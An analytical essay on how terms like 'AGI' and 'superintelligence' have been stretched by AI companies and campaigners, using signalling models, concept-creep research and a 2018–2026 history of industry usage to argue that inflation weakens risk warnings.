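# Inflation of AI capability terms and its effect on risk communication

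## What AGI, superintelligence and similar terms were coined to mean

Capability terms such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), "superintelligence" and "human-level AI" describe how capable an AI system is. "AGI" roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" means AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains. Researchers coined both terms for machines that nobody had built. Companies now use them for teams and products, and people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic use them in their warnings.

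On 30 June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, combined the company's AI businesses and projects into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 22 October the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and others called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the call, and its preamble lists "potential human extinction" among the dangers. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay on "personal superintelligence", Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, in which he describes an agent that plans baking recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. He also discusses "superintelligence beyond human capacity" and keeping humanity in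 control of it, so he uses the same word for the recipe planner and for something that might escape control.

Risk communication means telling the public or officials about a danger so that they can judge it and act. It depends on words with shared meanings because most listeners cannot inspect the hazard themselves. What they learn from a warning about superintelligence depends on what they think "superintelligence" means.

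### Where the words come from

The idea of a machine that surpasses human intelligence is older than the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

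Good called the machine the "last invention" people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes this condition when he quotes the passage in an extract from his book, available on the e-book service Bookmate. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) repeats the "last invention" line without the condition. Good also held that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not simply warning about it.

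Bostrom replaced Good's term with "superintelligence" in his 2014 book of that name. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane report that he defined it as any intellect well ahead of humanity in every domain of practical relevance, including scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom. A machine that proves theorems better than anyone alive but misreads people would not meet this definition.

"AGI" has two separate origins. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the term in a 1997 conference paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud meant AI that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and do the work of a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. The systems would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs such as running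 a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. This mattered to Gubrud because people tire, make mistakes and resist senseless wars, which had slowed weapons production during the Cold War but would not slow a fully automated war economy.

Almost nobody noticed Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and fellow researcher Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". By his account, Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. In the preface to the published book, *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) wrote that the body of work had never had a name before.

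Goertzel rejected the rival phrase "strong AI" for two reasons, one about its meaning and one about its connotations. Philosophers already used it for the view, named by John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. It also implied an opposite, "weak AI", which sounded to Goertzel like an insult to people who had built good systems.

According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, by 2000 people were using "artificial intelligence" for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres, and Legg's circle wanted a name for the field's original ambition. Mitchell, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, gives much the same explanation. In the same article Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time,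 calls AGI "a pejorative", because it sorted the field into people doing meaningful work and everyone else. AGI was therefore, from the start, a response to an earlier inflated term. Legg and Goertzel were using it to name a research programme, whereas Gubrud had used it to name a danger.

### What the definitions require

Since then the definitions have multiplied. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, collects several in its briefing *AGI*. Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare companies' definitions with researchers' in *Pathways to AGI*. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction* comes from the research community that adopted the term coined in 2002.

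| Definition | What a system must do | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, Gubrud, 1997 | Reason with general knowledge and replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation | The human brain |
| AGI, Wang and Goertzel | Work outside any narrow set of problems and generalise to fundamentally new areas | None stated |
| AGI, OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Act with high autonomy and outperform humans at most economically valuable work | "Humans", unspecified |
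| AGI, DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", 2023 | No single pass mark; separate ratings for performance and generality | From unskilled people to the best skilled ones |
| AGI by cognitive profile, DeepMind, 2026 | Match people on each of ten mental faculties | Ordinary people |
| Superintelligence, Bostrom, 2014 | Be significantly superior in all practical and relevant domains | Humanity |
| Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | Significantly outperform on essentially all cognitive tasks | All humans |

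OpenAI's definition ties AGI to the labour market. A tool that makes a worker faster does not qualify, however good it is, because the system has to be highly autonomous. Fletcher and Khan point out that the definition does not specify whether the system must outperform the best human at each task, a random person or the average, a complaint that applies to most company definitions. Other definitions leave out ability altogether. METR lists one based on 10% growth in world GDP and another based on $100 billion in profits, which a company could reach by selling a mediocre system for long enough.

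DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" rates a system's performance separately from its generality. A search engine recalls more facts than any person but can do little else, while early chatbots could attempt almost anything, mostly not very well. The performance scale runs from "Emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person. According to METR, the paper classed systems like ChatGPT and Gemini as "Emerging AGI", so researchers were already applying a qualified version of the term to products on sale.

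A cognitive profile has no overall score. Huxiu describes DeepMind's March 2026 framework, which has ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive function, problem solving and social cognition. The leading models at the time beat most people at mathematics, factual recall and pattern recognition, but did worse than ordinary people at learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and reading social situations. Under this approach, a model can be far above human level in some faculties and still not be AGI, because one weak faculty disqualifies it.

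### Five things that can happen to a term

Term inflation happens when people start applying a term to things that would not have met the standard it used to imply. Some of the five changes in meaning below inflate terms directly, and others only make inflation easier.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes the threshold for AGI dropping across three definitions. AGI once meant a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. Later it meant anything a person can do at a computer, and more recently most of the economically valuable things a person can do at a computer. The magazine dates the term to the mid-20th century, decades too early, but the threshold has dropped if the starting point is Gubrud's definition, which covers running a mine and piloting an aeroplane. The drop is much harder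 to see from Wang and Goertzel's definition, which never set a human standard. Those who issue warnings about AI also let thresholds slip. The Future of Life Institute's statement refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, which omits "significantly" and weakens "essentially all" to "most".

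Zuckerberg's essay uses "superintelligence" more broadly than Bostrom's definition, which covers every relevant domain. The essay describes a "superintelligent lawyer" and a "cybersecurity superintelligence", each superhuman in one field. If one field is enough, then chess computers have been superintelligent since the 1990s, and Fletcher and Khan's examples of the search engine and the spreadsheet would also qualify.

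El Louadi and Ben Romdhane observe that writers often use AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a Marine Corps University text, treats "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" as one thing and gives it roughly Bostrom's standard. Osmonbekov's (2026) Fortune article, *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, explains AGI as a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans. Both raise the bar for AGI. Treating the terms as synonyms can also lower the bar for superintelligence, since someone who does so and hears that AGI has arrived will conclude that superintelligence has too. The distinction was never sharp. Gubrud argued that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably surpass it, because a machine does not tire and its owners can copy it without twenty years of schooling.

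Some uses of "superintelligence" add a softening adjective. Zuckerberg writes of "personal" superintelligence, and Microsoft has "humanist superintelligence", which Fletcher and Khan describe as going far beyond human performance "in service of people". Some adjectives change what the term refers to. A "medical" superintelligence, for example, would have to excel only at medicine. "Personal" and "humanist" describe whose the system is or whom it serves, not its ability, so they change the connotation of a word that may still refer to something just as powerful and just as hard to control.

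Some people at AI companies now prefer other terms to "AGI". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, avoids "AGI" because it sounds like science fiction, Huxiu reports, and prefers "powerful AI". His colleague Ben Mann prefers "transformative AI" and, according to Fletcher and Khan, defines it with a test. An AI passes the test for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI, and transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money. This is easier to check than most definitions of AGI. Fletcher and Khan also note that OpenAI's Sam Altman increasingly describes the goal as superintelligence rather than AGI. Speakers may change terms to escape an awkward commitment or to be clearer, and the only way to tell is to compare what the old and new terms require.

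### The fixed-definition test

When a company in 2026 uses a word that researchers once reserved for hypothetical machines, the company may have stretched the word, or the technology may have caught up with it. The way to tell is to check whether the system meets the word's definition as it stood at an earlier date. If it does, the technology has progressed, and if not, the term has inflated. Sometimes the old definition is too vague to tell.

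OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Huxiu reports that it works for days at a stretch on projects that combine several trades. In abstract games it had never seen, with no rules given, it needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This makes a strong case that the model is AGI under Wang and Goertzel's definition, which requires breadth and generalisation to new areas, so calling it AGI in that sense is not inflation. It is also well above the lowest level in "Levels of AGI". Whether it meets the Charter's definition is less certain. When the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the length of task it can handle alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes, so whether it outperforms people at "most economically valuable work" depends on how much unreliability the work can tolerate.

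A Huxiu article argues that disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is evidence that it has not, because reaching AGI would end the dispute. This does not follow, since the article also gives four incompatible definitions of AGI, and people who hold different ones would keep disagreeing whatever a model could do.

Zuckerberg's baking agent is an easier case. CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg touts the potential of "personal superintelligence"* reports that Meta defines superintelligence as AI that teaches itself and surpasses human cognition. Planning recipes, ordering ingredients and monitoring sleep do not require that. But Zuckerberg offers these as examples of what Meta is building towards, and his forecast of superintelligence within a few years cannot be judged yet.

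The choice of date can decide the answer, as with GPT-6 Astra, so anyone who claims inflation has to specify the baseline. The fairest baseline is usually the definition that the same speaker or audience was using before. The test also covers only what a term literally refers to, not its connotations. In the institute's announcement, two actors who signed the same call for a ban describe superintelligence differently. Stephen Fry treats a power beyond human understanding and control as part of what the word means "by definition". Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains of AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising, which he says is "what these big tech companies mean" by the word.

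## Why sellers stretch a term and what listeners lose

A company that calls its product "superintelligent" gains prestige from a word that researchers had reserved for the most powerful machine they could imagine. Critics can rarely prove the company wrong, because existing definitions disagree and nobody has the authority to choose between them. The company gets almost all of the benefit but bears only a small share of the harm, because if listeners come to trust the word less, they trust it less from everybody, including people who use it carefully.

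Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, describe a similar combination in the term "AI". It has no clear referent, since people use it for models, products, research programmes and imagined future systems, yet it still confers prestige and suggests agency. They also use the word "glosslighting" for when AI researchers give narrow technical functions human-sounding names, which lets the researchers benefit from the associations and still deny having claimed anything by them. A company with a "superintelligence" team can likewise reply that the name describes a goal.

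### The market for lemons

Economic analysis of this problem goes back to Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars. Sellers know whether their car is good or bad (a "lemon"), while buyers know only how good used cars are on average. Since buyers cannot tell the cars apart, good and bad ones sell at the same price. Owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so some keep them. That lowers the average quality on the market and therefore what buyers will pay, so owners of the next-best cars leave as well.

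Akerlof gives a case in which the market disappears. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

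Akerlof's model of the used-car market can also describe how people use a word. A laboratory that calls something AGI only when it meets a demanding definition makes the word slightly more reliable for everyone who uses it. Akerlof likewise notes that the returns from selling good merchandise go mainly to sellers as a group. He also identifies two harms from dishonesty. Cheated buyers lose money, and honest sellers lose trade because buyers stay away. With warnings, the second harm is that people ignore true ones, and it is probably the larger of the two. A careful speaker who gives up the word is like an owner who keeps a good car off the market. Dario Amodei's avoidance of "AGI" fits the model only loosely, because he objects to how the word sounds.

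The analogy is imperfect because Akerlof's buyers know the average quality of what is on sale, so they aren't fooled on average, whereas people who hear "superintelligence" may have no idea how loosely companies use it. Akerlof also lists institutions that keep markets working when buyers can't see quality, including guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name works because disappointed customers can punish its owner by shopping elsewhere. Disappointed listeners can stop trusting Meta, which gives Meta some reason for restraint, but nobody owns the word "superintelligence" and would lose money if it became less informative.

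### When a label carries no information

Akerlof's sellers never describe their cars. Economists who study what happens when sellers do speak call a statement "cheap talk" if making it has no direct cost. Such talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm, Rayco, that will hire Sally for either a demanding job or an undemanding one, when only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it either way, she will claim high ability even if hers is low, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and falls back on its prior beliefs. If high and low ability are equally likely, Rayco's best choice under the example's payoffs is the undemanding job, and a high-ability Sally loses the better-paid one because Rayco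 can't distinguish her from a low-ability Sally.

AI companies are closer to the Sally who wants the better-paid job, because they would like investors, customers and recruits to think their systems are very capable, whether or not they are. A label carries no information if the speaker wants listeners to believe the same thing whatever the truth, can misuse the label without penalty, and has listeners who know both of these things. Farrell and Rabin add that ignoring everything a speaker says could be a consistent strategy for listeners even when the speaker has no reason to lie. They think this is absurd among people who share a language, because people start from a word's usual meaning and then ask why the speaker wants them to believe the claim.

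In most real cases, the seller wants listeners to believe somewhat more than the truth. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses such a speaker and shows that, in equilibrium, they can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the seller always wants listeners to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. Then at most two words can be informative, one for systems below 0.3 and one for systems above it. A seller whose system is at exactly 0.3 would like listeners to believe 0.4. The lower word makes them believe 0.15 and the upper word 0.65, which are equally far off, so this seller is indifferent, while every other seller prefers the word that fits. If the seller wants an exaggeration of 0.2, the boundary moves down to 0.1 and the upper word becomes vaguer, covering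 90% of the scale. At 0.25 the lower word disappears, and in this model the remaining word tells listeners nothing about capability.

Stretching a term usually carries some penalty, such as lawsuits or angry customers. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models speakers who face a penalty for misrepresentation. In that model, speakers still inflate almost everything they say, and some of them cluster at the strongest claims available, however heavy the penalty.

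This crowding matters a lot for warnings, because they use the strongest words. In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) used an earlier model with no upper limit to the scale and found that inflation need not destroy any information for people who understand it. If everyone exaggerates by a known amount, a sophisticated listener can subtract that amount and recover the truth. This stops working when speakers run out of stronger words. "Superintelligence" is near the top of the current vocabulary, so a speaker with something much more alarming to report has few stronger words to use. Companies can move up to a stronger word for a while, and Sam Altman's shift from talking about AGI to talking about superintelligence could be an example. He could equally have changed terms because his company had more or less reached the earlier goal.

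The 2007 model also covers audiences in which some people take the message literally and others fully correct for exaggeration. Suppose a seller wants its audience to rate a system 10 points above the truth on average. The seller has to exaggerate by 20 points if half the audience is credulous, and by 100 if only a tenth is. So, in this model, a more sceptical public hears more exaggerated claims, and the few people who still believe them end up further from the truth.

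### What hearing the word is worth

A small calculation gives a sense of how much a listener can lose. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 1% of AI systems have some dangerous capability, and companies use a term for it strictly, applying it to 90% of the systems that have the capability and 1% of those that do not. Out of 10,000 systems, 100 have the capability, and companies apply the term to 90 of them. They also wrongly apply it to 99 of the other 9,900. Someone who hears the term applied to a system should therefore think there is a 90 in 189 chance, or about 48%, that it has the capability.

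Now suppose companies loosen the term and apply it to 30% of the systems without the capability. The same 90 dangerous systems get the label, but so do 2,970 others, so only about 3% of the 3,060 labelled systems are dangerous. That share falls entirely because companies label more harmless systems.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the label counts as evidence. It is the rate at which speakers use the term when it is true, divided by the rate at which they use it when it is false. Strict use gives 90 divided by 1, which is 90, and loose use gives 90 divided by 30, which is 3. A listener updates a belief by multiplying the odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99 under strict use and 3 to 99 under loose use. About four independent loose uses would equal one strict use, since four threes multiplied together make 81, but companies that copy each other's marketing don't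 use the term independently. A regulator who inspected every labelled system would find a dangerous one in about every two inspections under strict use, and in every 34 under loose use.

No single company has much reason to hold back from using the label. The abilities that make a system dangerous are often the ones customers pay for, so a company can gain from the label even though it doesn't want to advertise danger. With the same figures, if one company labels one more product that lacks the capability, 189 labelled systems become 190, and the belief that the label justifies falls from 47.6% to 47.4%. Listeners' belief that this product has the capability rises from about 0.1%, the right figure for an unlabelled system, to 47%. Each such decision looks harmless to the company making it, but 2,871 of them lower the belief that the label justifies to 3%.

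The calculation also shows that counting how often companies use a term cannot distinguish a stretched term from technology that has caught up with it. Suppose companies still use the term strictly but a third of all systems now have the capability. They would label 3,067 systems out of 10,000, compared with 3,060 under loose use. The word would appear in press releases about equally often, but the label would justify 98% confidence that a system has the capability in the first case and 3% in the second. The fixed-definition test is therefore still necessary.

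### Who gets what wrong

Some listeners will not notice that companies have loosened the term. They assign a probability of 48% when they should assign 3%, so ordinary products impress or frighten them too much. Listeners who do notice apply a ratio of 3 to everybody. When a researcher who still uses the term strictly says a system qualifies, they assign 3% when they should assign 48%. This is reasonable if they cannot tell strict speakers from loose ones, and a speaker's sincerity does not fix the problem because listeners cannot detect it.

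If both kinds of listener hear the same sentence, some end up at 48% and others at 3%. They are likely to think this is a disagreement about AI, when it comes from how much each of them infers from one word.

The calculation covers only statements of the form "this system is superintelligent", so it leaves out another error. Many warnings say that superintelligence would be catastrophic if someone built it. A listener who learned the word from Zuckerberg's essay may think of an agent that orders baking ingredients, and find the warning silly because they misunderstand what the speaker is talking about, not because they think the speaker is exaggerating.

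These errors predict different things, so surveys and experiments can separate them.

| Listener | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Has missed the change | Credits labelled products with abilities they lack, more so as the label spreads | Beliefs about products do not depend on the label |
| Has noticed the change | Doubts warnings that use the term, even from careful speakers | Warnings do equally well with and without the term |
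| Learned the word from products | Takes the term to mean something mild, and worries more after reading a strict definition | People give a strict definition unprompted |
| Mixed audience | Gives widely spread answers, which move closer together once everyone has the same definition | The spread stays, so people do disagree about AI |

Averages are misleading here because believing too much and believing too little cancel out. If half the public answers 48% and half answers 3%, the survey average is 25.5%, which nobody believes. People may also change groups over time, and experiments on false alarms are relevant to how quickly disappointed believers become sceptics.

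### Concept creep

The stretching of terms is well studied in psychology. Nick Haslam's *Concept Creep* (2016) gave the process its name and examined it in abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. Each concept spread outward to new kinds of thing, which Haslam calls horizontal creep, and downward to milder things, which he calls vertical creep. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) gives the example of bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. The term later expanded to include adults at work and behaviour online (horizontal creep) and unrepeated or unintentional acts (vertical creep).

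Capability terms have expanded vertically to cover weaker systems, as when the threshold for AGI dropped, and horizontally to cover different kinds of things, as when "superintelligence" was used to name a corporate division.

*The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (Baes, Vylomova and colleagues, 2023) measures vertical creep. The study took 825,628 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2017 and collected the words that appeared within five places of "trauma". It scored each word for severity, using volunteers' ratings of how unpleasant and how emotionally intense the word was. On a scale from 2 to 18, "murder" scores 13.76 and "calm" scores 3.78. The average severity of the neighbouring words fell over the period, and the fall may be linked to the growing popularity of "trauma". The method would need little change to work for "superintelligence", though it would require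 words rated for capability instead of distress. Researchers have measured a comparable dilution of the label "nano".

Creep also affects how serious people think the original thing is. *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 1,819 Americans read marginal, severe or mixed examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. In every study, people who read the marginal examples judged the harm less serious than people who read the severe ones. Dakin and colleagues also expected that adding a few marginal examples to severe ones would reduce seriousness disproportionately, but they found inconsistent support for this. These studies are the closest experimental match to the listener who learns "superintelligence" from a recipe planner, though they did not test capability terms.

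Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that goes against concept creep. It covered studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. The criteria did not loosen in general between 1980 and 2013, although some disorders, such as autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did expand. The manual may have stayed more stable than everyday usage because it has written criteria, which AGI lacks. That would fit the argument about agreed tests, but this is only one comparison, and earlier analyses had suggested that the criteria did loosen.

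Haslam thinks concept creep comes mainly from growing sensitivity to harm, and he counts some of it as progress, since calling neglect "abuse" led people to treat it as a problem. Someone who stretches "bullying" wants listeners to take something mild more seriously, whereas a company that stretches "superintelligence" wants to impress customers without alarming them. The dilution could be worse for capability terms because the new examples are pleasant as well as mild, but that is a guess.

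### Objections

A change in a word's meaning does the most harm while the old and new senses are both current. The older senses of "AGI" and "superintelligence" are still in use alongside the newer ones, in books, open letters and company charters that people read today, and this overlap has come at the same time as the warnings about AI. Word meanings change all the time, and people manage. Baes and colleagues mention that "awesome" once meant inspiring awe and that "meat" was the Old English word for food in general. But no one was relying on "awesome" to tell them about a danger. If everyone eventually settles on the loose sense of the capability terms and people who warn about AI find another word, the problem will go away after some years of confusion.

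Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, makes a more careful version of the objection. Language is flexible, so speakers can add a qualifier or a description whenever a broad term would mislead. Spanish uses *dedos* for both fingers and toes, and Spanish speakers still tell them apart. An experiment also supports the idea that listeners adjust. In *Communication in context*, Casella, Kartik and colleagues gave one player $10 to share with another. The second player first received a non-binding promise and could refuse to play, in which case each got $2. In some games two senders competed to be chosen. Competition raised the average promise in the main laboratory data from $4.90 to $5.90, but the receivers did not expect more money and did not get significantly more, so a promise of $6 under competition meant roughly what a promise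 of $5 meant without it.

This is good evidence that inflation can be harmless, and it probably describes how investors listen to each other. But the players all knew the rules, knew how many senders were competing, and were talking about dollars. Even so, the same words meant different things in the two settings. Without competition, more than half of the people who promised $6 gave nothing, while under competition fewer than a fifth did. A receiver who did not know which game they were in would have misjudged the offer. The public is in roughly that position when it hears the same word from a laboratory, an advertisement and an open letter. Kitsik's argument also assumes that speakers want listeners to understand them exactly, but a seller who profits from vagueness has no reason to add the qualifier.

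Kitsik thinks inflation can still do harm, because collective attention is at stake. Terms such as "sexual harassment" draw attention because they provoke emotion and because institutions have committed to act on whatever falls under them. Her account is about categories of problem, so it applies to "superintelligence" only where people treat it as a problem, but it applies well there. Officials who have promised to act on superintelligence have limited time, and if the term is stretched to cover shopping assistants, they could spend some of that time on those.

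Loose use may also spread awareness. Someone who has never met the word "superintelligence" learns nothing from hearing it, however strictly the speaker uses it, so for that person even a likelihood ratio of 3 is an improvement. Haslam and colleagues report that people with broader concepts of mental illness have more favourable attitudes to seeking help, so a broad concept can get people to act. The best reply is that people's first association with a word matters. Product launches teach people to associate the word with convenience, and the bullying and trauma experiments suggest that mild examples make the serious cases seem less serious. It would take surveys, rather than theory, to find out whether familiarity outweighs this effect for AI.

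One objection is that people who issue warnings stretch terms too. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, calls this "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021). Such critics accept a company's boasts but present the product as terrifying instead of miraculous. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that alarm is marketing, since a company that warns its product could end civilisation implies that the product is immensely powerful. Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), calls such warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". The computer scientist Cal Newport calls them "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies* and argues that companies could promote useful products without them.

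Suppose this is right about the companies, and they would issue the same warning whether or not their systems were dangerous. The warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a listener should not update on it in either direction. It is no evidence that the system is safe, though critics sometimes write as if it were. The charge also doesn't fit everyone who warns. Prince Harry is not selling superintelligence, and people who call for a product to be prohibited are unlikely to be marketing it. Luccioni and LaCroix also describe AGI as something that does not exist. That is hard to maintain now that there is a strong case that GPT-6 Astra meets Wang and Goertzel's definition. Some of what sounded like hype a few years ago was an accurate forecast.

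Campaigners also have an incentive to stretch terms, because frightening words attract signatures and headlines. The Future of Life Institute's announcement defined superintelligence more loosely, just as a company might. Each careless use like this leads people to apply the term more often to systems that do not qualify, so listeners have some reason to discount the institute's warnings.

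## How AI companies have used the terms, 2018 to 2026

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stretch of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The Charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. Nobody could hold OpenAI to this promise without some idea of what AGI was, so the promise was only as clear as the Charter's definition of the term.

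In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought AGI had arrived. At about the same time its chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an irrelevant marketing term. Contracts, launch pages and interviews record how the company's use of the word has changed. They are good evidence of what executives said and what they stood to gain, but not of how listeners understood the terms. Journalists also pick out the most striking statements, so quotations are a poor guide to how often companies use the terms.

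### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its commercial rights covered only technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built AGI. OpenAI therefore benefited from a low threshold for AGI, which would let it keep its best systems to itself sooner, while Microsoft benefited from a high one.

METR's list includes a definition of AGI based on $100 billion in profits. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on that figure. It is a bad description of intelligence but a sensible contract term, because accountants can check it.

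The companies have since revised the clause twice.

| Period | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What follows for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2025 | OpenAI's board | No rights to the AGI system |
| From 28 October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel has to verify it | Keeps rights to models and products until 2032, but its share of OpenAI's revenue ends |
| After the 2026 revision | Nobody needs to | Nothing, because a fixed term has replaced the trigger, as Huxiu reports |

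The expert panel is the closest anyone has come to appointing an authority on what counts as "AGI". OpenAI's announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply, and the arrangement lasted less than a year.

While the clause was in force, a formal claim to have built AGI would have started a dispute with OpenAI's largest investor. That is a deterrent of the kind Kartik's model describes, although an unusual one, since OpenAI would also have gained from winning the dispute. Without the clause, an executive's claim that AGI has arrived has no effect under the contract. A claim from 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than the same claim from 2024 would have been, although the change does not prove that anyone at OpenAI became less careful.

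### Superintelligence from warning to brand

OpenAI used "superintelligence" as a warning before other companies used it as a brand. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and said in the announcement that superintelligence could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. A month later one of the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose name kept the concern about safety. By June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company".

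In July 2025, a month after creating Meta Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg published a letter titled "Personal Superintelligence", in which he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He contrasted Meta's plan to give everyone their own superintelligence with the plans of unnamed others to direct it centrally towards automating all valuable work. He mentioned new safety concerns, but mainly described superintelligence as a way to help people reach their own goals, be better friends and create things. His 2026 essay gives a similarly personal example, a recipe planner.

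Microsoft followed in November 2025. The October agreement had freed it to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and nine days later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its consumer AI division, announced a team to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence". He described systems that would solve particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain and stay within limits, and he contrasted them with an unbounded, highly autonomous system. "Humanist" therefore changes the meaning of "superintelligence" as well as its connotation, because a system that stays in one domain doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in all domains.

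Suleyman chose the narrower aim because he thinks unbounded superintelligence might be impossible to control. Campaigners make a similar argument when they ask governments to prohibit superintelligence, but Suleyman uses that word for the narrower systems he wants to build. A reader who knows only one of these uses could easily conclude that Microsoft is building what the campaigners fear, or that the campaigners want to ban a diagnostic tool.

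### The retreat from "AGI" in 2025, and the return

At the start of 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. In an interview the same week he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. He said that for each of the five levels OpenAI used to measure progress, some people would call that level AGI. Later in January, rumours spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Altman denied them and told fans to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

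In August 2025, after the launch of GPT-5, CNBC asked Sam Altman about AGI, and he replied that it was "not a super useful term" (republished in Newsio, *Sam Altman now says AGI...*, 2025). He said rapid progress had made the concept harder to define. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes people across the industry using the word less, only months after its leaders had talked about it constantly.

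Two explanations fit this. GPT-5 had disappointed some people who expected a dramatic leap, which gave OpenAI a reason to play down the goal it had been promising. AI had also become very good at some things while staying poor at others, so a single threshold was less informative than it had seemed in 2018. Altman's other remarks don't settle the matter. In an autumn interview, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he gave the company's goal as "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as if the choice of term hardly mattered. Someone who thought "AGI" too vague would not normally list it with two terms that are no clearer.

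Towards the end of the year, Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have gone by, and said of the term "we never defined that", Windows Central reported. OpenAI had defined it in the Charter and had made it the trigger in its most important contract. Altman may have meant that the definition was never precise enough to use, which is a fair criticism. In the same conversation he proposed moving on to superintelligence. His test for it, which is demanding and more specific than most, is whether an AI does a better job than any person, even one with AI help, as president of the United States, head of a major company or director of a very large laboratory.

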